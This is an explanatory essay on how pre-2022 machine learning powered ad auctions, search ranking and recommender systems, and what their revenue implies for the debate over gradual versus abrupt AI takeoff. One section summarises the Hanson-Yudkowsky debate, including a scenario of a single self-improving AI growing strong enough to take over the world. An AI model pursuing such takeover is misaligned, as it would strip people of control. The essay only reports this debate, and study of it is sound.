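# Machine learning in advertising, search and recommendation before 2022, and what its economic scale says about gradual AI progress

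## The question and the background it needs

In machine learning, engineers fit a program, called a model, to many examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In the two decades before chatbots became popular, large internet companies came to rely on such models to decide which advertisement, search result or video a person would see next. Few users looking at a feed or a page of results thought of it as artificial intelligence (AI). By 2021 a handful of firms, led by Google and Facebook, were earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year from services in which these models ranked what users saw.

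In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), the economist Timothy Bresnahan described AI as already in large-scale use, both in user interfaces and in "consumer–product matching engines", with "hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue". Yet much recent writing about AI and the economy starts in 2022. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, begin with ChatGPT's arrival that year. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, look for AI's effect on American productivity since late 2022. A San Francisco Fed timeline (2026) comparing AI with electricity has one entry for data-driven machine learning in the 1990s and another for ChatGPT's release. Journalists also count from that release, as in The Irish Times' *ChatGPT turns four, but is the AI boom running out of steam?* (2026).

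There are decent reasons for starting in 2022. Rubinton and Patro write about generative tools in particular, and American productivity growth picked up around then. But the earlier industry was also easy to overlook. According to Bresnahan's chapter, its systems did not replace human work at the level of the task, because no one had been choosing an advertisement by hand for each of billions of page views. The industry was also concentrated. On a 2024 panel, published in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bresnahan called American use of AI "extremely deep and extremely narrow". He saw very impressive commercial applications in a couple of dozen companies, the two biggest being Meta (Facebook's parent) and Alphabet (Google's). He estimated that about 6 percent of American companies had an AI-based application that management or the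 chief information officer had heard of. By contrast, Rubinton and Patro report that 55 percent of people in the United States used generative tools by August 2025.

How we interpret the earlier period matters to the debate over whether AI will have large economic effects long before it can do most of what people do, or only once it can.

### What the systems predict

Pre-generative machine learning means the learned systems that companies used to predict, rank or classify before text and image generators became products in 2022. The boundary is a little rough, since OpenAI was already selling developers access to its text generator GPT-3 on a small scale in 2021. The older systems were narrow, meaning that their makers built and trained each one for one kind of task. For example, a model that estimates whether someone will click on a shoe advertisement cannot book a flight. General AI, or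 AGI, would be a system that could do most of the intellectual work that people can do.

An advertising system predicts how a person will respond if shown a particular ad. The usual measure of response is the click-through rate (CTR), the share of an item's appearances that end in a click. An ad that appears 1,000 times and draws 20 clicks has a CTR of 2 percent. Because that figure is an average over everyone who saw the ad, the firm wants a predicted CTR, which is a model's estimate of the chance that one user will click on one item. The same ad might have a predicted CTR of 5 percent for a marathon runner and 0.05 percent for somebody else.

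A search engine predicts which pages will satisfy the person who typed a query. Engineers cannot measure satisfaction directly, so they train the engine on proxies such as clicks or the ratings of paid reviewers.

A recommender system picks and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for a particular user, often without a query. It predicts from past behavior what that user will watch, play or buy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues give as examples Spotify's "daily mixes" of music, the titles Netflix selects for each subscriber, and the tailoring of products at the retailers Amazon and Zalando. One common method, collaborative filtering, relies on other people's choices. If most viewers who liked one film also liked a second, the system offers the second film to the next person who likes the first. Many of these systems represent a user, item or word as an embedding, a list of numbers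 that the system adjusts during training so that similar things, such as two viewers with the same tastes, get similar numbers.

### The business around the models

Prediction was only one part of Google's and Facebook's businesses. Both had audiences of billions, who came to look something up or to see their friends. They had records of what those people did, which a newcomer with equally good algorithms would lack, and they ran auctions in which advertisers bid for a place on the page. Google also paid phone and browser makers to make its search engine the default, so it received queries from people who never chose it. All of this would have brought in money even if engineers had written the ranking rules by hand.

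The parts of such a system are hard to separate. *Tech Firms In the Middle* (2020), a set of slides on the economics of platforms, starts with the problem of matching participants when there are many on each side. Random matching would probably be a bad experience, and information about preferences is hard to get, so the platform guesses from past behavior. These guesses also affect pricing. An ad interrupts the user, so the firm has to weigh that disruption against the advertiser's payment. It can include its estimate of that disruption in the auction as a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. The slides also describe a "spiral of success", in which an item near the top of a list gets more clicks whatever its quality, and those clicks move it higher still. A model that learns from clicks is therefore learning partly from its own earlier placements, which may account for some of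 its apparent accuracy.

The part of a firm's revenue due to machine learning is its actual revenue minus its counterfactual revenue, the revenue it would have earned without machine learning. Suppose a firm earns $100 billion from advertising and would have earned $70 billion with hand-written rules. Machine learning then accounts for $30 billion, even if a model contributed to every sale. Nobody observes counterfactual revenue directly. The closest substitute is a holdout experiment, in which a firm withholds a feature from a random group of users and compares them with everyone else to measure what the feature adds.

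### The dispute over takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. The best-known debate about how it would unfold began in November 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, on the blog they shared. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities through self-improvement.

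Hanson opened with an imaginary company that improves its own tools in private, uses the better tools to improve them again, and continues until it can dominate most industries. He then pointed to a real team that had come close to trying this, led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his group showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, having displaced little. Hanson argued that this happened because tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky thought AI would differ because at a certain point in its development it would become able to improve itself, and its abilities would then rise steeply within a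 single project.

By December, Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that one AI could grow in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected that an AI would need some years of work to reach a critical point, then grow by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and keep growing after that. He said his argument would hold equally well if the rise took two years. They disagreed at least as much about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across a whole economy as about how long it would take.

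Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than that technology. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as now the leading defender of gradual change. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will build a slightly worse version of general AI before anybody builds the real thing, and that the worse version will already change the world a great deal. He and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, partly live on the chat service Discord, where Yudkowsky answered that a precursor can contain most of a technology and have almost none of its effect. Neither is entirely certain of his view, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

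The usual labels, "slow" and "fast" takeoff, are a little misleading, because in Christiano's "slow" version AI transforms the economy before the most powerful systems exist. "Gradualist" and "discontinuity" are clearer names for the two views. On the gradualist view, weaker AI will have very large economic effects for years before the most powerful AI arrives. On the discontinuity view, AI may have modest economic effects until a system crosses a threshold and its effects rise abruptly.

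Christiano stated his view as a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. On the gradualist view, the world economy will grow at roughly that rate before it grows any faster, whereas on the discontinuity view, output could stay near its old trend until general AI arrives.

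A takeoff that passes the test could still feel abrupt to people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* takes a simple case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the total is 2 when AI output reaches 1. Over the next year AI output rises to 3 and the total to 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI output reaches 1, it is only 1/81, and the total is about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubles over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Annual growth in those years is about 2.5, 7, 20 and 50 percent, so an economy could go from near-normal growth to doubling in a single year within about half a decade and still count as a "slow" takeoff.

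Christiano's prediction also holds only by a small margin. It would fail if AI output quadrupled each year. The first one-year doubling of total output would then begin when AI produced half as much as people, and total output would have grown by only about half in the four years before.

The Astral Codex Ten essay explains why the dispute matters in practice. If change is gradual, governments and companies will see it coming and can test weaker systems before stronger ones exist. If it is sudden, the necessary safety methods must be ready beforehand, with little chance for trial and error.

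Advertising bears on an assumption behind Christiano's test, that AI well short of general AI is already worth a great deal and becomes worth more as it improves. It is too small to decide the test itself either way, because hundreds of billions of dollars a year is less than 1 percent of world output.

### Three questions and three positions

People who cite the advertising business in this dispute often conflate three questions: how large the industry was, how much of its size was due to machine learning, and what either fact implies about general AI.

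Company accounts largely establish the size of the industry's revenue, but not how much of it machine learning caused, because no firm reports what it would have earned without its models. Even knowing both would leave room for disagreement about general AI. Someone who thinks general AI depends on an ingredient that click models lack would have little reason to change their mind, even if learning were proven to have brought in every dollar. If learning brought in only a tenth, a gradualist could fairly reply that tens of billions of dollars a year is a lot for systems that can do so little. But if it added almost nothing, the industry's size would reflect the internet's value and reveal very little about AI.

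Three positions compete over the evidence:

- Gradualists hold that a large AI industry existed well before general AI, as their view would lead one to expect.
- Defenders of the discontinuity view hold that value from narrow systems says little about how general AI will arrive, because generality may come from something those systems never had.
- Others accept that the revenue was large but hold that the economic gain was small, because much of the money was spending that moved from elsewhere.

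That last position depends on more than what advertisers spent. Search engines and feeds are free to use, so most of what users got from them is consumer surplus, the value of a good to its users beyond what they pay for it. A firm's revenue does not include this surplus.

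## How predicting clicks and interest produced revenue

Advertisers on a search engine usually pay by the click, so an ad that nobody clicks earns the engine nothing. Each page has room for only a few ads, and the engine has to choose them before the user acts. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described the system that estimated the chance of a click for Google's search ads. In the slides for their talk, McMahan and colleagues argued that payment by the click aligns incentives, because the engine earns money only from ads that people choose to click. This slightly overstates the alignment, since people also click on misleading ads. But payment by the click does explain how an engine could earn more from the same visitors and advertisers by predicting clicks more accurately.

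### From a query to a price

When somebody types "running shoes" into a search engine, the engine matches the query to keywords that advertisers have already chosen. Each advertiser has also set the most it will pay for a click. The ads that match become candidates to be shown.

For each candidate ad, the engine assembles features, the facts from which it will predict a click. *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes the features that Microsoft's search engine Bing used. They included the ad's text, its advertiser and the page it led to; the words of the query; and context such as the time, the user's location and earlier searches. Engineers turn these features into a long list of zeros and ones, with a position for every value a feature can take. Gender took two positions at Bing, and user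 identity about a billion. At Google the list could have billions of positions, but only a few hundred were nonzero for any one impression (one showing of one ad).

The standard way to turn such a list into a probability is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

Here x is the list of features and w is a list of weights, one for each position. The product w·x adds up the weights of the features that are present, and the rest of the formula converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted CTR. A sum of −4.6 gives a prediction of about 1 percent. If the ad's title also contains the words of the query (weight 1.1) and the user is searching in the evening (weight 0.55), the sum rises to −2.95 and the prediction to about 5 percent.

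The engine then ranks the candidates by bid × predicted CTR, which is the revenue it could expect from one showing if the advertiser paid its full bid. In fact the winner pays less. Its price is the lowest bid with which it would still have matched the runner-up:

price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's predicted CTR) / winner's predicted CTR

Economists call this a generalized second-price auction. Suppose two advertisers compete for one place. Advertiser A bids $2.00 a click for an ad with a CTR of 1 percent, while advertiser B bids $0.50 for an ad with a CTR of 5 percent. Over a thousand views, A's ad would get 10 clicks and B's would get 50, so they score $20 and $25, and B wins although A bid four times as much. B pays only $0.40 a click, the lowest bid that would match A's score, so its 50 clicks bring in $20.

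Now suppose the model wrongly puts B's CTR at 3 percent. B's score falls to $15 and A wins. A gets 10 clicks and has to pay $1.50 for each to match B's score, so the engine earns $15. The better prediction raised revenue by a third with the same user, ads and bids.

If each bid equals what a click is worth to the advertiser, B receives $25 worth of clicks for $20, and A would have received $20 worth for $15. The winner gains $5 either way, so the engine collects all of the extra $5 in value from showing the more valuable ad.

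This does not mean that revenue always rises with accuracy. In the table, the true CTRs stay fixed and only the model's estimate for B changes.

| Estimate of B's CTR | Winner | Price per click | Revenue per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | A | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| 4.5% | B | $0.44 | $22.22 |
| 5% (correct) | B | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| 8% | B | $0.25 | $12.50 |

If the engine overestimates B's click rate, B appears so far ahead of A that the engine charges it too little. A slight underestimate makes B's lead look smaller than it is and raises the price B pays, so the engine can earn the most in a single auction by predicting B's click rate slightly too low.

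Google used this deliberately. Its internal slides on ad pricing, released as an exhibit in the antitrust case United States v. Google, describe squashing, which moves every predicted CTR in an auction toward the highest one. If squashing raises A's predicted CTR from 1 to 1.2 percent, A's score rises to $24. B still wins but now pays $0.48 a click, so revenue rises from $20 to $24 although users see the same ads. If squashing raises A's predicted CTR to 1.5 percent, A wins the place, people click less, and revenue drops to about $17. The slides describe such lost clicks as a drawback for the designers to minimize.

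The federal court that ruled against Google in that case in August 2024 found that squashing made winners pay more on average. Google also charged advertisers for "formats", the extra links and text in an ad. In a 2017 experiment it raised format prices sharply for 15 percent of advertisers for six weeks, and about half of the initial revenue gain lasted. From 2019 it used a third mechanism, which sometimes swapped the scores of the top two ads at random, so an advertiser who wanted to be sure of winning had to bid more. An economist who testified for the government estimated that the price of a click on a text ad doubled between 2013 and 2021. Squashing altered a model's output, but none of these mechanisms added knowledge of what users wanted. Some of Google's revenue growth therefore came from pricing rather than from better prediction.

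Google's actual score also has a term for the annoyance an ad causes:

score = bid × predicted CTR − β

Google's staff call β the "blindness" cost, because people who see too many useless ads learn to ignore ads. An ad with a negative score does not appear, even if the slot stays empty. If β is $5 per thousand views and B is the only candidate, B pays a reserve price of $0.10 a click, so that its 50 clicks from those views cover the $5.

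The bid can also come from a prediction. Google now offers software that bids on an advertiser's behalf. If a sale is worth $40 to the seller behind ad A, and the software predicts that 5 percent of people who click will buy, it can bid up to $2.00 per click.

### Learning from the outcome

After showing the ad, the engine records its features and whether the user clicked. Each record becomes a training example with a label y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The training program scores the earlier prediction p by its logarithmic loss:

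loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

When the model predicts 5 percent, the loss is about 0.05 if no click comes and about 3 if one does. To reduce the loss, the program adjusts the weight of each feature that was present by an amount proportional to p − y. At this prediction, a click raises those weights by 0.95 of a step and a non-click lowers them by 0.05. If one showing in twenty draws a click, the one large increase cancels the nineteen small decreases, and the weights do not change on average. Training on this loss therefore moves predictions toward the frequencies in the data.

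A model is calibrated if its predictions match how often people actually click. Microsoft (2016) described this in slides on the Bing model as "2% prediction means 2% clicks". Calibration isn't necessary for a system that only sorts items, because any adjustment that preserves the order leaves the list unchanged. It matters in an ad auction because the prediction also affects the price. In the simple auction, a model could double every estimate and the same ad would still win at the same price, because the factor of two cancels out. Uneven errors, such as underrating only B, can change the winner or the price. With a blindness cost, even uniform errors matter, because doubling every estimate would push some useless ads above zero.

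Google's program updated the model as new clicks and non-clicks arrived, and it had to read each example only once. This kept the model current and made it practical to train on enormous data sets. But the engine collects data only on the ads it shows. If the model wrongly estimates B's chance of a click at 3 percent, A keeps winning, and no new data about B arrives to correct the error.

Graepel and colleagues treated the choice of which ads to show as a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. An engine that always shows the ad with the best current estimate earns more now but may never find a better ad. Showing ads with uncertain estimates costs some revenue now but produces data needed for later predictions.

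### The click models of 2009 to 2014

Microsoft chose Bing's click-prediction model through a company-wide competition. adPredictor, the entry by Graepel and colleagues, tied for first place in one round, won the next on prediction accuracy, and had replaced Bing's earlier predictor by the summer of 2009. It adds up weights much as logistic regression does, but uses a slightly different curve, the probit, to turn the sum into a probability.

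Its main novelty was to represent each weight as a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single number. The curve is wide for a feature the model has rarely seen, so a single click can shift it a lot. After thousands of impressions the curve is narrow, and one more click hardly matters. The width also helps the search engine decide which ads to test. An ad with an average estimate of 3 percent and a wide range might well have a true CTR of 5 percent, so there is reason to show it and find out. An ad with the same average and a narrow range has probably been shown enough already.

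Google's model had a simpler structure. McMahan and colleagues chose plain logistic regression with billions of weights over a deep neural network, which has many layers of calculation between input and output. Using a single layer let them train on larger data sets than any they had seen reported.

One of Google's improvements was to give each weight its own learning rate, which controls how quickly the weight changes and falls as evidence about that weight accumulates. The engineers illustrated the reason with a model that has to learn how often each of ten coins lands heads, when somebody flips one coin far more often than the others. If every adjustment shrinks as the total number of flips grows, the model will barely respond to a rarely flipped coin by the time it comes up. Separate learning rates have an effect similar to that of Bing's narrowing curves. They made the model 11.2 percent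 less likely to rank an ignored ad above a clicked one, in a setting where the engineers considered a 1 percent reduction large.

Much of the paper is about memory, because Google copied each trained model to many data centers. A training method called FTRL-Proximal set a weight to exactly zero, so that it took up no space, unless there was strong enough evidence for it. In some models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples, so the program could wait until it had seen a feature a few times before giving it a weight. In one test, this cut training memory by 66 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 64 cut the space for weights by 75 percent, with no measurable loss.

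Facebook's users typed no query, so far more ads were eligible for each view than in search. Dominowska (2014) wrote in the abstract of a conference talk that Facebook's ad ranking evaluated "many trillion" possible matches a day. The company had over a million advertisers and more than 750 million daily users.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) introduced a model that combined logistic regression with decision trees. Logistic regression adds the effects of features, so by itself it cannot represent an effect that depends on a combination of them. For example, a nightclub ad may appeal to young people in the evening, but not to young people in general or to everyone in the evening. Engineers at Google and Bing could build such combinations by hand and give each its own weight. A decision tree finds them by repeatedly splitting the data, for example by whether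 the user is under 30 and then by whether it is after 6 p.m. Facebook's system ran each ad impression through many trees and used the end point it reached in each tree as a feature in the logistic regression. The combined model outperformed either method alone by more than 3 percent.

### Choosing among millions of items

*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) compares recommendation to search, with the user and the situation in place of a typed query and a ranked list as the result. The paper's system recommended apps from the more than one million in Google Play and had about ten milliseconds to respond. It could not score every app in that time, so it first retrieved a short list using learned models and hand-written rules, then ranked that list with a model that required more computation.

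YouTube's recommendation system had the same two stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one neural network that finds candidate videos and another that ranks them. The models had about a billion parameters and trained on hundreds of billions of examples. The blog The Morning Paper summarized both stages in a 2016 post with the same title.

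The first network learns an embedding for each video. It computes a user's embedding from the average of the embeddings of the videos they have watched, along with their searches, location and demographic details. To score a video for a user, the system multiplies the matching entries of the two embeddings and adds the products. For a user at (0.9, 0.1), a running video at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and an opera video at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of entries, and engineers don't decide what any of them stands for. Because similar videos get similar embeddings, the system can search for the videos nearest to the user without scoring every one, which narrows millions of videos to a few hundred.

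Two details of the training had a large effect. YouTube's engineers got better results by training the network to predict the next video a person watched from the earlier ones than by training it to predict a video chosen at random from the middle of the person's history. People watch episodes in order, and often discover a popular artist before moving on to obscure ones. A model trained on past data also favors old videos. The engineers corrected much of this bias by giving the model the age of each training example as an input, then setting the age to zero for live predictions.

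The second network can use hundreds of features for each candidate, many of which YouTube's engineers still designed by hand. It ranks videos by expected watch time, because ranking by predicted CTR favors videos with deceptive titles that people click and then abandon. Suppose YouTube shows two videos a thousand times each. The first gets 50 clicks, and those viewers watch for four minutes on average. The second gets 100 clicks, but those viewers watch for only half a minute on average. The second video has twice the CTR but produces 50 minutes of viewing, compared with 200 for the first.

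To predict those minutes, YouTube kept logistic regression and weighted each click by the time the person spent watching. The odds the model learned were therefore the weighted clicks divided by the non-clicks. For the first video, the odds are 200/950, or 0.21, close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per showing. For the second, they are 50/900, or 0.056, against a true average of 0.05. The approximation works because most showings do not lead to a click.

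Cheng and colleagues dealt with a weakness of embeddings. An embedding can suggest a pairing that nobody has tried, which a table of past behavior cannot do. But it assigns some degree of affinity to every pairing, including those between people with unusual tastes and apps that would not interest them. A plain logistic model can memorize exceptions instead. It can have a feature that equals 1 only if a user has installed Netflix and the system is now offering the music service Pandora, and it can learn a weight for exactly that case. Wide & Deep adds the two approaches together inside one logistic formula:

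p = σ(w_wide·[x, φ(x)] + w_deep·a + b)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve used in ordinary logistic regression, φ(x) is the hand-built combinations, a is the output of a neural network fed with embeddings, and b is a constant. Google trained both parts at once, so the "wide" part needed only enough combinations to correct the "deep" part's mistakes. In a live test, the new model raised installs by 3.9 percent over the previous model.

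The system trained on more than 500 billion examples, each recording whether a user installed an app after seeing it. Engineers started each new model with the previous one's embeddings and wide weights to avoid training from scratch whenever new data came in. At peak times the servers scored over 10 million apps a second.

By the end of the decade, embeddings had also become central to Facebook's published design. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) combined the lines of work on recommendation and click prediction in a model called DLRM, whose code was also released. DLRM first looks up an embedding for each categorical feature, such as a user's identity or a topic the user likes. A small neural network turns the continuous features, such as age, into one more list of numbers, the same length as each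 embedding. DLRM then compares every pair of lists with the same multiply-and-add operation that matches a user to a video, and a second small network converts the results into a probability. A public set of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo has 26 categorical features, which gives 27 lists and 351 comparisons for each impression.

Comparing embeddings in pairs takes far less space than storing a separate weight for every combination of user and item. With a million users and a million items, the weights would take a trillion numbers, nearly all of them for combinations that never occur, while embeddings of 32 numbers each would take 64 million. Naumov and colleagues doubted that combinations of three or more features were worth the extra computation.

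Even so, the models grew very large. Single embedding tables took up several gigabytes, and Naumov and colleagues wrote that such a model could have several orders of magnitude more parameters than the usual networks for images or language. But most of those parameters belong to particular users or items, and each prediction uses very few of them. The tables were so large that Facebook had to divide them among many processors, while each processor kept its own copy of the much smaller neural networks.

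Companies used models of this general kind widely. *Supporting Massive DLRM Inference Through Software Defined Memory* (2021) lists product selection at Amazon, film choices at Netflix, personalized ads at Google and feed ranking at Facebook as examples. By 2026 companies had extended the design more than they had replaced it, though a few had begun to generate recommendations directly. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes DLRMs as widely adopted, with some using transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots) and some reaching petabytes in size.

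### Weighing likes against comments

A social media feed has no single event to predict. A user may like a post, comment on it, share it, linger over it or hide it, and these do not all mean the same thing. The usual solution is to predict each action separately and add up the predictions with weights:

score = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each v is the value the company places on it. Suppose a company values a like at 1, a comment at 10 and a hidden post at −50. The model gives a holiday photo a 10 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a comment and a 0.1 percent chance of being hidden. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A political post has a 4 percent chance of a like, a 3 percent chance of a comment and a 0.2 percent chance of being hidden. It scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and appears first. If the company cuts the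 value of a comment to 2, the photo scores 0.07 and the political post scores 0, so the photo appears first even though the predictions are the same.

The models learn the probabilities from users' behavior, but that data doesn't determine how much a comment should count relative to a like, so people at the company decide. They can test different weights on random groups of users and see which group returns more often or stays longer, but someone still has to decide whether returning or staying is the right goal. YouTube made such a decision when it switched from clicks to watch time. Much of what a feed shows therefore depends on the goal management chooses, and a more accurate model would optimize for a poor goal more effectively.

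A feed also earns money differently from a page of search results. The posts are free, and longer visits give the company more places to put ads. Witnesses in the Google case described search ads as a response to what a person has just asked for, while social media ads have to rely on weaker evidence, such as which accounts the person follows and how long they look at things. A search engine could choose a reasonable ad from the query "running shoes" alone. Without a history of the user's behavior, a feed would have much less information for choosing ads, so more of its advertising value probably comes from prediction.

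### How much of search ranking became learned

Google doesn't charge for ordinary search results, but good results bring people back, and some of their queries are valuable to advertisers. An internal document in the antitrust case calls a query for a tennis racquet a "strong indicator of interest in buying a tennis racquet". Google sells ads only on queries that an advertiser will pay for, and shows at most four text ads on a page.

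Google also chooses the ordinary results in stages. Out of trillions of pages on the web, it keeps hundreds of billions in its index. For a given query it retrieves tens of thousands, scores several hundred in detail, and puts about ten at the top. The scoring combines many signals, each measuring how well a page suits the query or how good it is in general. Google's first famous signal, PageRank, rates a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. For years engineers hand-wrote most of the rules for combining signals and checked changes against paid raters' judgments.

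Even then, the engine depended heavily on data from its users. The court described a signal called Navboost, which records the results people clicked after each query. It used 18 months of data until 2017 and 13 months after that, and 13 months of Google's data was equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's. Another signal, QBST, learns which words should appear on a page that answers a query, so a search for "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue" favors pages that mention the White House.

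Remembering clicks in this way works poorly when a query is new or rare, because there are few clicks to remember. Rare queries are common when taken together. In a comparison of 3.7 million distinct queries on Google and Bing, 93 percent appeared only on Google. From 2015 Google added systems that generalize from queries it has seen to ones it has not. RankBrain, introduced that year, was the first widely known example. In 2019 Google began using BERT, a language model that interprets each word in light of the words around it. Such technology helps the engine recognize that someone searching for "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets" wants a vacuum cleaner, not an apartment or a pet. The newer systems needed about a billion training examples, while the older signals used up to a trillion.

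They still learned partly from users. One ranking model, RankEmbed BERT, used 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters, according to a Search Engine Roundtable (2025) report on a later ruling in the case. The report also quoted a finding that most of Google's signal for a page's quality came from the page itself.

The court found that the language models supplemented the older signals but did not replace them. One of the models, MUM, performed at an essentially human level on a measure where Google's earlier BERT-based ranker had done poorly. Google still kept Navboost and QBST, and balanced the models' outputs against theirs. The older systems could still do better in some respects, such as freshness. An internal document described Navboost as historically one of the most powerful ranking components.

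Google had another reason for keeping them. Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, testified that deep learning systems are much harder to understand, and that there was "no sense in which we have turned over our ranking" to them. Engineers wanted to be able to find out why a bad result had appeared and fix it. That is difficult if one large network produces the whole ranking, and easier if its score is one of many signals in a structure people designed.

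The court did not say what percentage of the ranking was learned, and any figure would depend on what counts as machine learning. RankBrain and BERT clearly count. Navboost mostly memorizes, but its contents come from users' clicks rather than an engineer's judgment, so it counts too if machine learning means any system that learns from data in order to rank things. The definition makes a large difference to estimates of the revenue Google would have earned without machine learning. Without its neural networks, Google in 2021 would still have had Navboost and the clicks of most of the world's searchers, but if it could not learn from clicks at all, it would have had to rely on links, the text of pages and its engineers' rules, and would probably have been a much worse search engine.

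## The case that a large AI industry already existed, as gradualists would expect

Gradualists can fairly call the business of using machine learning to choose ads, search results and feed posts a large AI industry, and it grew while AI was still far from general. They support their case with the industry's size and Paul Christiano's 2018 argument that AI should become valuable gradually.

### The size of the industry

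Google's advertising revenue was $209.5 billion in 2021, up from $146.9 billion in 2020, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Q4 search ad revenue*. Meta reported $114.9 billion, up from $84.2 billion in 2020 and $69.7 billion in 2019. Amazon, which sells ads in its product search results, took in about $31 billion. The three firms together made roughly $355 billion from advertising in 2021.

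Google and Meta also got most of their revenue from ads. In the last quarter of 2021, ads brought in $61.2 billion of the $75 billion in revenue at Google's parent company. Over the whole year, Meta's apps made only $0.7 billion in revenue from sources other than ads.

The total includes Google's revenue from ads on other companies' sites, much of which it passes on to them. The pandemic had also pushed a lot of shopping online, which made 2021 an unusual year. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed the fourth-quarter growth to broad spending by advertisers and strong online activity by consumers, with retailers contributing by far the most. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, gave more credit to AI, saying in the results announcement from Alphabet (2022) that "deep investment in AI technologies" was improving Google's most important products. A year later, in the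 announcement from Meta (2023), Mark Zuckerberg named the company's "AI discovery engine" and its short videos, called Reels, as major reasons people were using its apps so much.

Computing workloads are better evidence than executives' statements to investors of what kind of AI a company relied on, because executives have an obvious reason to mention AI. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *The Architectural Implications of Facebook’s DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, measured inference, which means running a trained model to get predictions. Recommendation models took about 80 percent of the computing cycles that Facebook's data centers used for inference, and two of those models alone took 59 percent. All of the company's image and language models took the rest.

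*Cross-Stack Workload Characterization of Deep Recommendation Systems* (2020) gives a similar share of cycles, but also reports that recommendation needed more than ten times the inference capacity of vision and language. That ratio is higher than the 80/20 split in cycles, perhaps because capacity measures the machines a company sets aside, while cycles measure the work those machines do. On either figure, Facebook used most of its daily AI computation to decide what to show people. The figures leave out training, and heavy use doesn't prove that a model is valuable, but a company doesn't usually keep that many machines running for something unimportant to its business.

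Even some specialists had overlooked recommendation models, which were the largest use of deep learning at one of the largest companies using it. Computer hardware researchers had mostly worked on other problems, and *RecNMP: Accelerating Personalized Recommendation with Near-Memory Processing* notes how little research had gone into making these models run efficiently, given how much computing they used.

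No company's accounts show how much of the $355 billion came from machine learning, but even a tenth would be about $35 billion a year.

### An industry that replaced nobody

In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects*, Bresnahan called these systems "core production technologies", meaning that the firms could not make their product without them. However, the systems did not take over any tasks from workers.

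Bresnahan found that the systems that match consumers to products involve capital deepening, in which a firm puts more capital into a task without taking a person off it. Most predictions about AI and the economy start instead with what economists call factor substitution, in which a machine takes over a worker's task and the firm replaces labor with capital. An electronic toll reader, for example, replaces a toll collector.

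Suppose a website shows every visitor the same banner ad, and its owner then buys servers and trains a model to pick a different ad for each visitor. Nobody loses a job, because a program was already placing the banner. The owner now has more equipment per employee and a more valuable service to sell. An economist who looked for AI by counting automated tasks would have found almost nothing here, however much the ads earned.

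Jobs can still disappear when one whole way of doing business replaces another. An online store with a good recommender competes with shops that employ sales clerks. If customers move online, the shops need fewer clerks, even though no machine has taken over the clerks' individual tasks. Bresnahan argues that this system-level substitution depends at least as much on what the new system offers as on what it costs. Customers may well prefer the online store for its range even if its prices are the same.

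For the same reason, he expected AI to affect work much as earlier information technology had. Computers slowly shifted whole systems of production toward more capital, less labor and more highly skilled workers. He saw no good reason to expect AI to differ in the long run, and he thought its early spread looked similar.

AI can become a big business without being able to do any person's whole job, which supports the gradualist case. The point about slow spread is less helpful to it.

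### Christiano's argument, and how advertising fits it

Christiano expected a slightly worse version of general AI to come first because it would be easier to build. He thought that if the most powerful AI could double world output in a year, an earlier one might increase it by 50 percent in a year, and he expected them to arrive years apart.

Worse versions of the advertising systems came first, and they made money. The reported gains from one design to another were often small, a few percent for Facebook's decision trees and for Google's "wide and deep" model. Companies publish their successes, so the typical experiment probably gained less.

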